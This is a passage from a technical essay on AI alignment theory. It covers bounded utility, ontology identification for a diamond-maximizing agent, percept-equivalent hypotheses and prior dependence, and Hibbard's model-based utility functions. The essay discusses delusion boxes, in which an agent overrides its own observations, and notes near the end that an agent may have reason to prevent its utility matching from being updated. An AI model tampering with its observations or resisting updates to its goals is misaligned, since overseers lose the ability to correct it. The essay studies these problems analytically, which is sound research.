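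### Why the utility needs a bound

Mennen's proof assumes a bounded utility function. De Blanc's divergence theorem covers only functions of percepts. For other functions, he wrote, whether expected utility diverges depends on the function, though his argument might extend to some of them. Expected utility does diverge for a function that simply counts diamonds, even if the agent's life has only one cycle.

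Take a family of programs, one for each whole number $n$, that all print the same percepts and also record $2^n$ diamonds in a room that the camera never shows. The programs differ only in the bits that specify $n$. A simple code can write $n$ in at most $2\log_2 n + 1$ bits, so the program for $n$ has a weight of at least $C/(2n^2)$, where the constant $C$ accounts for the part that all the programs share. It adds at least

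$$\frac{C \cdot 2^n}{2n^2}$$

to the expected number of diamonds. This is about $5C$ for $n = 10$, $1{,}300C$ for $n = 20$ and $600{,}000C$ for $n = 30$. The terms keep growing, so the sum is infinite. Because the programs all print the same percepts, experience can never separate the extravagant ones from the modest ones. If the same happens for every action, the agent has no basis for preferring one to another.

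De Blanc had to cover functions that grow far more slowly than $2^n$. His proof constructs a search that takes any target number and finds a series of percepts whose utility is at least that large. The search runs the utility calculation on all possible inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time, so a calculation that never finishes doesn't block the others. An environment then only has to print the percepts the search finds. The targets are the largest numbers that short programs can print.

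Bounding $u$ also removes the problem here. De Blanc considered this perhaps the simplest remedy, and also mentioned using a smaller set of hypotheses or an uncomputable utility function. A designer could score $n$ diamonds as $n/(n+1000)$, which never reaches 1. Going from one billion to two billion diamonds would then raise utility by only about 0.0000005, so the agent would accept a large risk to later diamonds to protect the first few thousand.

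### Finding a diamond in an arbitrary program

In Mennen's description, $u$ only has to compute everything that happens when the agent acts in a given program and decide how desirable it is. Heinisch doubted that this solved the problem of delusion boxes, since someone must still specify which programs contain them. The same difficulty arises with the diamond. Program A might use one bit to record whether the diamond is in the vault, program B might store the position of every atom in the building, and program C might contain only a rule for drawing the usual camera image. A function that reads A's bit would give a meaningless result on B, and C doesn't represent the diamond at all.

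Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, call this the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the set of states or entities a model uses to describe the world. The standard example is Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer, a program meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, assumes the program has unlimited computing power. The goal also looks easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

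Even so, the entry finds no general rule for deriving a statement about carbon from the internal workings of an arbitrary Turing machine. In one of its examples, a program predicts the percepts by simulating another universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. To count diamonds with this program, $u$ would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and locate its concept of diamond. This would work only if the civilisation had already estimated how many diamonds the agent's own world contains.

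Hay could count gliders because all his hypotheses described the same kind of board. The entry tries this approach on physics with an agent called AIXI-atomic. Its programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, so they allow only hypotheses that simulate worlds of classical atoms. Every hypothesis gives each atom a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. A fixed rule translates simulated light hitting the webcam into percepts, so the agent can test its hypotheses against experience.

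### From atoms to nuclei

Real carbon atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons. When AIXI-atomic sees results from nuclear and quantum experiments, it cannot adopt nuclear physics, because its hypotheses don't include the true world. The simplest hypothesis left may be a world of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the number of diamonds in the world outside that computer. Arbital leaves open what the agent would do.

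Allowing the nuclear hypothesis doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes programmers who label training examples by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model of the world. The system later develops a model containing protons, neutrons and electrons, in which atoms are not basic objects. The tool may then find no carbon, so every outcome in the new model gets the same score.

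For example, suppose the nuclear model has a probability of 99.9% and an odd model with basic carbon atoms has the remaining 0.1%. Running a diamond factory would make a million diamonds if the nuclear model is right and none otherwise. Another action would make one diamond if the odd model is right and none otherwise. The tool finds no diamonds in the nuclear model, so the factory scores 0 and the other action scores 0.001. The agent abandons the factory because of a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false.

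A person in the agent's position would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and would keep counting diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it. Rebinding can also require a decision about values. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 but forms the same bonds, and the original definition doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The entry compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees once we know they have some of the mental abilities we value in people.

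To ask its programmers, the agent would need to find them in its new model, which raises the same problem if the old model defined a programmer as a collection of basic atoms. The problem can also arise without new physics. An agent that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its model may lose track of them long before it discovers anything about nuclei.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to build machine learning systems that robustly pursue goals defined on the state of the environment instead of on sensory data, a problem they called "generalizable environmental goals". They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long run if it depends on the system not knowing something it could discover. AIXI-atomic fails that test because it works only until the agent learns about nuclei.

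The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran into the same obstacle in its report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a model to report what it knows. The report is structured as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. The builder tries a series of strategies with richer training data, but they all fail at ontology identification.

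### Is the problem an artifact of the example?

A commenter on the Arbital entry argued that the diamond maximizer makes the problem look harder than it is. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees would fail for human values. A system that learned what a programmer is from its percepts could use the same learning method again after its model of physics changed. Its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to might adjust automatically. The commenter still accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

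Soares had proposed something similar. If a system can infer a model of the world from its data, it might also infer what the labels in its training examples refer to, and reinterpret them whenever it finds a better model. He called this promising but thought it needed new ideas before anyone could state it formally. He expected it to require a better understanding of models with several levels of description, since people think of a diamond as an object far more often than as an arrangement of atoms.

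Relearning a concept after each change of model requires less of the designer than Mennen's formula, in which $u$ has to score every program with non-zero weight from the first cycle on, including programs the agent will soon rule out and programs whose internal states nobody has examined.

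## Programs that agree on every percept but differ inside

A state-based utility function has to score some programs that give the agent exactly the same percepts. When Heinisch raised delusion boxes, Mennen replied that some programs will mimic another program's communication with the agent while doing something else in the background. He thought AIXI could deal with this fairly easily, since it considers both the mimics and the programs they mimic. An agent that cares only about percepts can ignore the difference, but one that cares about the background has to decide how strongly to believe in each program, and its percepts will never help it decide.

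### Percept-equivalence

Two environment programs $q$ and $q'$ are percept-equivalent if they print the same percepts in response to every sequence of actions of every length:

$$U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m) = U(q', a_1 \ldots a_m) \quad \text{for all } m \text{ and all } a_1 \ldots a_m .$$

The requirement that $q$ and $q'$ agree on every percept also covers actions that the agent will never take. If even one untried action would make them print different percepts, they are not equivalent, because the agent could tell them apart by taking that action.

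Suppose that the agent has a history $h$. If $q$ would have printed the percepts in $h$, then so would $q'$, so the agent either keeps both programs or drops both. If it keeps both, they keep their relative weights, as surviving programs always do:

$$\frac{w(q \mid h)}{w(q' \mid h)} = \frac{2^{-\ell(q)}}{2^{-\ell(q')}} = 2^{\ell(q') - \ell(q)} .$$

Observations never change the relative probability of two programs that agree on every percept. A 20-bit program is four times as probable as an equivalent 22-bit program before the agent has seen anything, and still four times as probable after a million observations.

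This fixes part of the agent's expected utility in advance. Group the programs into classes, each containing all the programs that are equivalent to one another. For a fixed sequence of actions $a$, the expected utility is

$$\sum_{C} W(C \mid h)\, \bar{u}_C(a), \qquad \bar{u}_C(a) = \frac{\sum_{q \in C} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, u(q, a)}{\sum_{q \in C} 2^{-\ell(q)}} ,$$

where $W(C \mid h)$ is the total posterior weight of the class $C$. Experience changes $W(C \mid h)$, but it never changes the average $\bar{u}_C(a)$, which depends only on the utility function and the lengths of the programs.

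The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example in which the agent doesn't see its rewards and only one observation is possible, so it learns nothing from what it observes. The best policy is always to take one action under the first hypothesis and always to take a different action under the second. No action does irreversible damage, and the agent knows which hidden states carry a reward, but it still can't learn how to behave.

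A designer could replace the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has seen. This leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged, and it resembles Heinisch's averaging over programs. But the essay points out that the replacement changes the agent's regret, which is how much less the agent expects to earn than a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. The reference agent then has to calculate its rewards as if it didn't know the hidden facts either. In the example, it loses its advantage even though the real agent has learned nothing.

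### Building equivalents by padding

Every program has equivalents like these, and a short construction produces them. Consider a machine $T$ that reads a program $q$, runs it, and passes all actions and percepts through unchanged. On a spare part of its tape, $T$ also records a diamond in a sealed room that nothing else in the simulation can reach. Because $U$ is universal, some prefix $p$ makes it behave as $T$ does. The program $pq$ is therefore percept-equivalent to $q$ but contains one more diamond. If $p$ has $c$ bits, then

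$$\ell(pq) = \ell(q) + c ,$$

and $pq$ has $2^{-c}$ times the weight of $q$. The number $c$ is the same for every $q$.

Padding can also remove a diamond. Let $T$ simulate a world with an empty vault and a computer that runs $q$ and feeds the results to the camera. The computer still stores a record of the diamond, so the padding removes the diamond only if the utility function distinguishes a diamond from a simulation of one. AIXI-atomic's giant computer is a hypothesis of this kind.

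An extra diamond that exists whatever the agent does may add the same amount to every action's score and so leave the choice unchanged. But what happens in the hidden room can also depend on the agent's actions. $T$ could destroy the diamond there if the agent ever guards the vault, while another machine could destroy it unless the agent guards the vault. The two prefixes give the agent opposite incentives, and whether these cancel out depends on the prefixes' lengths.

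A bound on utility limits the effect of any one prefix. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and the prefix has 30 bits, the padded program has about a billionth of the weight of $q$ and can barely change expected utility. If the prefix has two bits, the padded program has a quarter of the weight of $q$. The prefix's length depends on which universal machine the designer chose.

### Why percept predictions survive a change of machine

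The standard defence against this dependence is the invariance theorem, which rests on the fixed length of an interpreter. If the interpreter that allows $U$ to run programs for another universal machine $V$ has $c$ bits, then for every sequence of percepts $e$ and actions $a$

$$\xi_U(e \,\|\, a) \ge 2^{-c}\, \xi_V(e \,\|\, a) ,$$

and the same holds in the other direction with another constant.

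A constant factor matters little for prediction, because the agent drops every program that predicts a wrong percept, however large an advantage the machine gave it. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states that, for a deterministic computable sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Changing the machine changes that length, and therefore the bound, by at most a constant.

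Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a more general form of the argument. Any two Solomonoff priors give positive probability to the same events. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, two such priors almost surely converge as they are updated on the same data, so the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event shrinks to zero. Convergence can still fail on a set of sequences to which the priors give probability 0, and Neth notes that there are sequences on which two Solomonoff priors never converge.

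When there is little data, predictions depend heavily on the choice of machine. After ten zeros, a prior based on an ordinary machine may predict another zero, while a prior based on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine may predict a one, because the two machines treat different operations as basic. The next bit shows which prediction was right. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that for any short sequence one can choose a machine that predicts any given continuation, and recommends making the sequence long by putting existing scientific knowledge at the front.

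For percept-equivalent programs, the invariance theorem limits how far changing the universal machine can shift the odds between two kinds of internal state. If the interpreters that translate between the two machines are $c$ and $c'$ bits long, the odds can change by a factor of at most $2^{c + c'}$. With two 100-bit interpreters the limit is $2^{200}$, and no amount of data reduces it, because the programs agree on every percept.

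*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that reward-maximising AIXI may never come to act optimally if it has a bad universal prior. That problem differs from this one because some untried action would expose the mistake.

The protection of percept predictions holds for the ideal mixture, which is uncomputable, and Neth argues that computable approximations lose it. He uses a construction by Putnam that, for any computable prior, builds a sequence by choosing at each step the bit to which the prior assigns the lower probability. The sequence is computable, but the prior never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of 0. Another approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. One of the two must then assign a positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. For any agent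 that could be built, a few percept predictions may therefore also depend permanently on the designer's choices.

### The vault with a glass diamond

The vault from the earlier examples shows how the choice of machine can change which action the agent takes. We add a third program, A′, in which the stone in the vault has always been glass. Glass and diamond look the same on camera, so A′ prints the same images as A after every action. We also add a third action, selling the sealed vault to a dealer who pays a fixed price without looking inside. Selling has utility 0.4 and leaves the camera blank under every program. For the other two actions, utility is still 1 if a diamond stays in the vault and 0 if not.

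On the first machine, A is 20 bits long, B is 21 and A′ is 22, so their weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Guarding earns 1 only under A. On the second machine, A and A′ swap lengths.

| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A (diamond stays if guarded) | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| Weight of B (diamond lost) | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Weight of A′ (glass all along) | 1/7 | 4/7 |
| Chance of a diamond image after guarding | 5/7 | 5/7 |
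| Expected utility of guarding | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| Expected utility of taping the lens | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of selling | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The agent guards the vault on the first machine and sells it on the second. It makes the same predictions about the camera on both, because A and A′ always print the same images and their combined weight is 5/7 either way.

Watching the vault for longer doesn't help either. If the agent guards and sees a diamond, it rules out B, but the odds of A against A′ remain 4 to 1 on the first machine and 1 to 4 on the second.

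Converting the goal to a history-based utility doesn't remove the dependence on the machine. By Heinisch's formula, the history "guard, then a diamond image" has a utility of 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0 = 4/5 on the first machine and 1/5 on the second. Wyeth and Hutter write that their general class of utility functions includes earlier suggestions for AIXI-like agents, such as Mennen's. Anyone writing such a function for the vault still has to choose 4/5 or 1/5.

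### Treating the prior as a belief

One reply is that the agent has done nothing wrong, since people also have beliefs about things they can't check. Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) argues this with the example of a photon sent into the void between superclusters of galaxies. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nobody on Earth will be able to interact with the photon after a certain time, even in principle. Yudkowsky argues that we should still believe the photon exists, because a program in which photons vanish when they are out of reach needs an extra law, which makes the program longer.

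Solomonoff's scheme penalizes a program for the length of its code but not for the memory it uses, so a program that simulates billions of galaxies can be as short as one that simulates a single galaxy. Yudkowsky distinguishes invisible things that well-tested laws imply from additional invisible things, such as a speck of dust that the photon hits on its way out. He says an additional invisible thing should keep its prior probability, and the constant ratio ensures this.

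The distinction also explains how an agent can learn about hidden facts at all. Suppose that the agent can test every stone except the one in the vault, and that it considers four programs:

- In a 20-bit program, every stone is diamond.
- In another 20-bit program, every stone is glass.
- In a 25-bit program, every stone is diamond except the one in the vault.
- In another 25-bit program, every stone is glass except the one in the vault.

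At first the chance that the vault holds a diamond is 1/2. If the agent tests another stone and finds diamond, it rules out both programs in which that stone is glass. The remaining two have odds of $2^5$ to 1, so the chance rises to 32/33, or about 97%. Testing a thousand more stones leaves it at 32/33. Tests of visible stones can support a general law that also covers the hidden stone, but the weight of an exception for the hidden stone still depends on program length.

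This reply works best when the alternative needs a new law of nature. A single forged stone doesn't, because the same physics allows either a diamond or a piece of glass in the vault. Yudkowsky admits that initial conditions count against a model if its predictions depend on them, and a commenter objected that the positions of the quarks are as much a part of the program as the laws. Whether the diamond or the glass has the shorter description then depends on the encoding.

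Another commenter asked what there was to argue about, since believing that the universe ends at the limit of observation doesn't change anyone's expected experiences. Yudkowsky's example shows why the belief still matters to people who care about things they will never observe. If we could send a spaceship to found a colony so far away that its inhabitants could never send a message back, whether the launch was worth the effort would depend on whether they would go on existing.

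A designer who accepts the prior as a belief gives up the claim that the universal mixture is neutral. Neth finds no principled reason to prefer an ordinary machine to a gruesome one, and long-run convergence can't provide one for percept-equivalent programs. Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that the question of which universal machine to use had no answer in sight.

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't settle the question. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a predictor that has a prior over machines as well as over programs. If that prior includes every universal machine, the method yields the same class of priors as Solomonoff's, so the designer has to choose weights for the machines instead of choosing a single machine. The paper concludes that any subclass of universal machines with properties desirable for induction can't assign arbitrary weights to machines or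 mixtures.

An observer also cannot separate the agent's beliefs from its values by watching its behaviour, because within a class of equivalent programs the action formula uses only the products $2^{-\ell(q)}\, u(q, a)$. On the second machine, a designer could bring the value of guarding back to 4/7 by multiplying the utility of a diamond under A by 4, but would need to know both the program and its weight.

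### Equal utility for equivalent programs

A designer who doesn't want choices to rest on untestable beliefs can require that $u(q, a) = u(q', a)$ whenever $q$ and $q'$ are percept-equivalent. In the vault, A and A′ must then receive the same score for guarding. If that score is 1, guarding is worth 5/7 on both machines, and the agent guards on both. Taping the lens can still score 0, since utility also depends on the actions.

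*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defends this kind of rule. In its example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates money to protect people in Africa from malaria. She may never see the result, but the people exist and someone could measure how they are doing. By contrast, the essay compares caring about a difference that no experiment could reveal to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence changes nothing in the world. It therefore assigns rewards to "instrumental states", which are defined by their observable consequences.

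A utility function that obeys the rule can still depend on more than the history. Suppose the agent can also burn the stone in the vault. Diamond burns to carbon dioxide and glass melts, so a program with a glass stone now gives different percepts after that action and is no longer equivalent to A. An agent that wants to keep its diamond won't burn it, and while it only guards the stone, its history is the same under both programs. Unlike a history-based function, one that takes the program as an input can give that history the value 1 if burning the stone would produce carbon dioxide and 0 if the stone would melt.

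The prior still has some influence here, because the agent doesn't run the test and so the odds between the two programs don't change. But an experiment could answer the question, and the agent may find a safer test.

The rule excludes some values that people seem to hold. In the distant colony example, suppose one program lets the colonists live on and another deletes them as soon as they are out of reach, unless the agent is on board. Both programs give the agent the same percepts whatever it does, so they must have the same utility. The agent can still value the launch, for instance by what it would see if it went along, but it can't prefer the program in which the colonists survive.

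The agent's own death raises the same difficulty in a more practical form. The essay describes a bodyguard robot that can save a person from assassins only by blocking the bullets with its body. Once it does, it will receive no further informative percepts, whether the person lives or dies. If the model represents death by one special observation that repeats forever, every death is the same instrumental state and has the same reward, so the robot can't base its decision to sacrifice itself on what happens afterwards.

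The essay considers letting the dead agent continue as a ghost that observes the world but can't act, and calls the idea very fragile. Another option is to allow many dead states that look the same but have different rewards. This makes the bodyguard's choice easy to describe, but it brings back rewards that no experiment can detect and gives up any guarantee that the agent learns to act well.

### Limiting the hypotheses

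The remaining option is to stop treating every program as a hypothesis. Arbital's entry on *ontology identification* argues that a set of hypotheses can exclude most programs and still contain an explanation for every computable sequence of percepts. One of its examples uses dynamic Bayesian networks, models whose variables influence one another from one moment to the next. They can represent any Turing machine with bounded memory. Because these networks are causal models, a utility function could refer to the cause of a picture of a diamond, which it couldn't do with an arbitrary program.

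The entry calls this example unrealistic and adds that it may fail if the only natural way for such a network to represent the world is to simulate some other program. It then suggests a richer language of objects, causes and categories, in the hope that the simplest successful hypothesis in that language would already include "diamond" as a category. The utility function would then only need to find that category in a list. Other designs give each hypothesis an interpretation map that translates its states into a fixed ontology.

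A shared structure makes it easier for a utility function to distinguish A from A′, but it doesn't determine which is true. A network in which a diamond causes the picture and a network in which glass causes it can both be admissible. To exclude A′, the designer would need a rule such as "only a diamond can cause a diamond image", which would also exclude real forgeries.

If the designer's structure doesn't fit the real world, percept-equivalence also keeps the agent from discovering the mistake. AIXI-atomic's giant computer reproduces the results of every nuclear experiment, so the agent can't learn from any experiment that its atoms are not basic. Arbital notes that an agent which gives probability 0 to all worlds made of quarks behaves exactly like one which gives them all the same utility, so an agent whose designer excludes a kind of world acts as though it doesn't care what happens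 there.

Even with the correct structure, some hypotheses still predict the same percepts. Two worlds may follow the same physics and differ only in whether a departing photon hits a speck of dust once it is out of the agent's reach. Their relative weights depend on how many bits it takes to describe the speck in the designer's language.

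## The view that utility should be matched to one learned model

Mennen's utility function scores every program in the mixture. Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should instead learn one model of its environment and then apply its utility function to that model's internal states. He arrived at the idea by considering his own motives. He wrote that he believed his dogs were resting in the kitchen and cared whether they were happy. He judged their happiness from his beliefs about them because he could neither see nor hear them.

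The designer of such an agent has to write the utility function before the agent learns its model, and so doesn't know what variables the model will contain. In Hibbard's proposal, the designer therefore writes descriptions, called specifications, and an algorithm later looks for the parts of the model that fit them.

### Choosing one program

Hibbard uses stochastic programs, which can make random choices while they run. He argues that a single stochastic program is a simpler model of a noisy world than a mixture of deterministic ones. After a history $h$, the agent adopts the program

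$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-\ell(q)} ,$$

where $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ produces the observations in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$. By Bayes' theorem, this is the most probable program given the history.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a program prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives them 0.125, so the agent adopts the fair-coin program if it is even one bit shorter. If the world prints 1 in 80% of cases, each observation favours the biased program by about 0.28 bits on average, so about 72 observations can make up for 20 extra bits of length.

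The adopted program usually leaves some doubt about its own internal states, because different random choices can lead to the same observations. Let $z$ be a complete sequence of internal states that fits the history, and let $u_q(h, z)$ be the utility of the history together with those states. Hibbard defines the utility of the history as the average

$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z), \qquad q = \lambda(h) .$$

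*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives an example of how to find the probabilities. A program with two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, starts in $s_0$ and prints three observations. It could have done so by staying in $s_0$ at the first step, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024, or by moving to $s_1$ at the first step, with probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. The two routes are the same after that. Given the observations, the probability of the second route is 0.2/0.224, or about 89%. If utility is 1 when the program visited $s_1$ at the first step and 0 otherwise, the history has a utility of about 0.89.

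The result is a number for each history, as in Heinisch's conversion, so the agent can use it in the ordinary planning formula. Unlike Heinisch, who averages over programs, Hibbard averages only over the possible states of one program.

### Training first, then a goal

A new agent has no model to apply this formula to. Hibbard therefore gives it a training utility until some time step $M$, which makes it take actions that help it learn. The 2015 book suggests rewarding the agent for reaching histories that it considered improbable. The designer can fix $M$ from experience with similar environments, or the agent can set $M$ itself by checking how well its model predicts. In many real settings the agent should keep learning after $M$, so Hibbard lets it alternate between the two utilities.

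What the designer can write depends on what the designer already knows, and Hibbard distinguishes three cases:

- The designer knows the environment completely, as in chess. The designer can program the model in advance, and the utility function can refer to it directly.
- The designer knows something about the environment, but it is too complex and changeable to program in advance. Hibbard puts the physical world in this category, and his proposal is meant for it.
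- The designer knows nothing about the environment, so a model-based utility function is impossible.

He adds that the alternatives also fail if the designer knows nothing about the environment. Such a designer cannot say which observations are good. Relying on a reward assumes that the environment accurately signals what the agent should do, which is already significant knowledge.

In the middle case, a specification can be a text, an image, a sound, a table of numbers or a mathematical description. A designer might specify a person by name, address, physical description and photographs, and define utility as 1 when that person is healthy and 0 otherwise. Once the agent has a model, the utility function searches the model for a structure that fits the specification. If it finds none, the agent may fail, or it may continue learning in case a better model contains one. The match may also change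 as the model improves.

### A hidden variable in a seven-step cycle

Hibbard's first example has an environment with three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step,

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1} \text{ with probability } \alpha = 0.99, \text{ otherwise the opposite value},$$
$$r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1} .$$

The operation xor gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. The agent observes two variables, $o$ and $p$, which normally show $s$ and $v$. It never sees $r$. It controls four action variables, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. If it sets $b$ to 1, then $o$ and $p$ show $c$ and $d$ instead, so $b$, $c$ and $d$ together make a delusion box. Hibbard proves that the agent leaves this box off once it has learned the right model.

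The utility function, written in advance, is 1 when $a$ equals the environment variable that neither $o$ nor $p$ shows, and 0 otherwise. As long as the 1% exception doesn't occur, the environment repeats the following cycle.

| Step | $s$ | $r$ | $v$ | Agent sees ($o$, $p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
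| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |

An exception usually moves the environment to another place in the cycle. But an exception at step 7 sets all three variables to 0, and they stay at 0 until the next exception.

Hibbard argues that a long enough training period gives the agent enough information to recover these rules. The variables $o$ and $p$ have only four combinations, so they cannot track seven steps on their own. The agent can also override its observations for a few steps and then stop, after which the sequence usually continues as if there had been no override. Hidden variables must therefore track the position in the sequence, and the model needs at least three of them to cover seven steps.

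The model also needs a rule for each of the three hidden variables and for $o$ and $p$. Copying alone can't produce the cycle, so at least one rule has to combine two variables, and the shortest model has one such rule and four that only copy. Hibbard wrote a short Java program to test all 1,458 candidates of this kind. Only the true rules reproduced the cycle, and the program found them twice because the inputs of xor can be swapped.

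As long as $b$ is 0, $p$ always equals the value that $o$ had two steps earlier, so the copying from $s$ to $r$ to $v$ must be exact. The randomness must therefore come from the rule for $s$. The fraction 99/100 is short to write, and a longer training period rules out other short fractions, such as 98/100.

Hibbard presents this as an argument, not a proof, because coincidences can mislead the agent. If the exceptions fell mostly on steps when $a$ was 1, the agent might learn that $s$ depends on $a$. He considers this very unlikely after long training. The book supports him with a bound. On histories generated by the true program, the chance that a particular program $k$ bits longer is more probable than the true one is at most $2^{-k}$. The book also allows for a small chance that unlucky early exceptions mislead the agent however long the history becomes.

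Once the agent has the model, the specification matches $r$, and the utility function becomes "1 if $a_t = r_t$, otherwise 0". The agent can maximize it without ever observing $r$, because $r$ takes the value that $o$ had one step earlier.

### A variable the agent can see

In the second example, the goal concerns something the agent observes. The environment again has variables $s$, $r$ and $v$, but $r$ and $v$ now count to four repeatedly. The environment gives $s$ a new random value on one step in four and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The agent has one observation variable, $o$, which shows $s$ unless the agent overrides it. Utility is 1 when the agent's previous action equals the current value of the variable it observes.

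This specification could refer to either $o$ or the variable it displays, $s$, so the agent has to tell them apart. It can do this by overriding $o$ for a step or two just after $s$ has changed. When it stops, $o$ returns to its earlier value, so another variable must have stored that value. The model then contains both $o$ and $s$, and the specification matches $s$. The agent needs an accurate model only of how $s$ behaves. It predicts $s$ correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, which gives it an average utility of 0.875.

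### Can anyone compute it?

A function of the agent's model is useful in practice only if the agent can compute it. Hibbard's Proposition 1 gives three conditions under which it can. The model must be either a finite Markov decision process (a table of probabilities for the next state, given the current state and action) or a finite dynamic Bayesian network. The procedure that finds the model must finish, though the model it finds may be only approximately the best. The algorithm that matches the specifications must also always halt, though it may report that nothing matches. The utility $u(h)$ is then computable because it is an average over sequences of states, and a finite model has only finitely many sequences of a given length, so the average is a finite sum.

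When he wrote that paper, Hibbard knew of no algorithm for finding the most probable program, so he proposed searching a limited set of programs. His *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, published later the same year, gives such an algorithm. Some program of $n$ bits stores the observations in $h$ and prints them in order. It gives the history a probability of 1, so its score is its prior weight, which is $4^{-n}$ in this version. (He uses 4 instead of 2 because one valid program may be the beginning of another, so Kraft's inequality doesn't apply.) A program longer than $n$ bits has a smaller weight and cannot give the history a probability above 1, so it scores lower. The agent therefore only needs to check programs of up to $n$ bits.

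The running time of this search grows exponentially with the length of the history, so the result matters mainly for theory. The result also requires excluding the programs with unlimited memory that AIXI allows. Hibbard considers this harmless, citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold at most $10^{120}$ bits. Proposition 1 assumes that the matching algorithm exists, but no comparable result covers that algorithm.

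### Specifications that match nothing, or several things

Each example's specification fails in the other example's environment. In the second environment the agent sees neither $r$ nor $v$, so "the variable that is not observed" fits two variables. In the first it sees both $s$ and $v$, so "the variable that is observed" also fits two. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may fit no variable or several, and he calls the specification a prior assumption about the environment that the agent needs to function properly.

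He replies that people who design an agent for the physical world will probably be able to make valid assumptions about it and write specifications flexible enough to fit whatever model the agent learns. This is plausible for people and buildings, which designers know well. But a more flexible specification is also more likely to fit the wrong thing. A loose specification of a diamond, such as "a clear, sparkling stone", will fit something in most models, but it will also fit a piece of cut glass. A strict one, such as the rule about carbon bonds, may fit nothing once the agent learns about nuclei, as in Soares's example.

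The toy examples also avoid the hard part of the matching. Both specifications describe a variable by its relation to the agent's own observations, which have the same names in every model the agent might learn. Nothing comparable fixes the meaning of "John Smith" or "healthy". Hibbard points to active research on recognising people and objects, but says he will not discuss how matching works and assumes the utility function includes an algorithm for it. Recognition software usually takes a picture or a recording as input, whereas Hibbard's agent would have to recognise John Smith in the internal states of a program it wrote itself.

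One way to fill this gap is to learn the matching from examples. The essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns a model of the world only by trying to predict well. The system separately trains a classifier, which takes the model's state as input and sorts cases into categories, on examples people provide of building a bridge and of not building one. If the model changes, the system can retrain the classifier on the same examples, so this approach could also handle a change of ontology, as Soares hoped.

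The essay finds a serious flaw in this approach. People have labelled the examples, so the rule "whatever people labelled as building a bridge in this training set" fits them at least as well as the intended rule, and fits better if a labeller makes a mistake. More examples can't correct this, because the label on any new example would also be the one people gave it. The essay suggests also asking people to judge imaginary cases, including worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The system would then have to explain its models in terms people understand, which the essay regards as a large problem in its own right.

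Even if the matching algorithm works, it has to run again whenever the model improves, and the agent may have a reason to prevent this. The agent judges its plans by its current utility function, and a new match could lead it to pursue something that this function doesn't value. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. His later designs try to remove the inconsistency, first by having one agent learn a model and another act.

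### What happens to the rejected programs

An agent that adopts one program also adopts its answer to every question on which percept-equivalent programs differ. These programs give any history the same probability, so the formula for $\lambda(h)$ always ranks the shortest of them highest. Hibbard notes that the agent will therefore never adopt the true program if a shorter one is equivalent to it.

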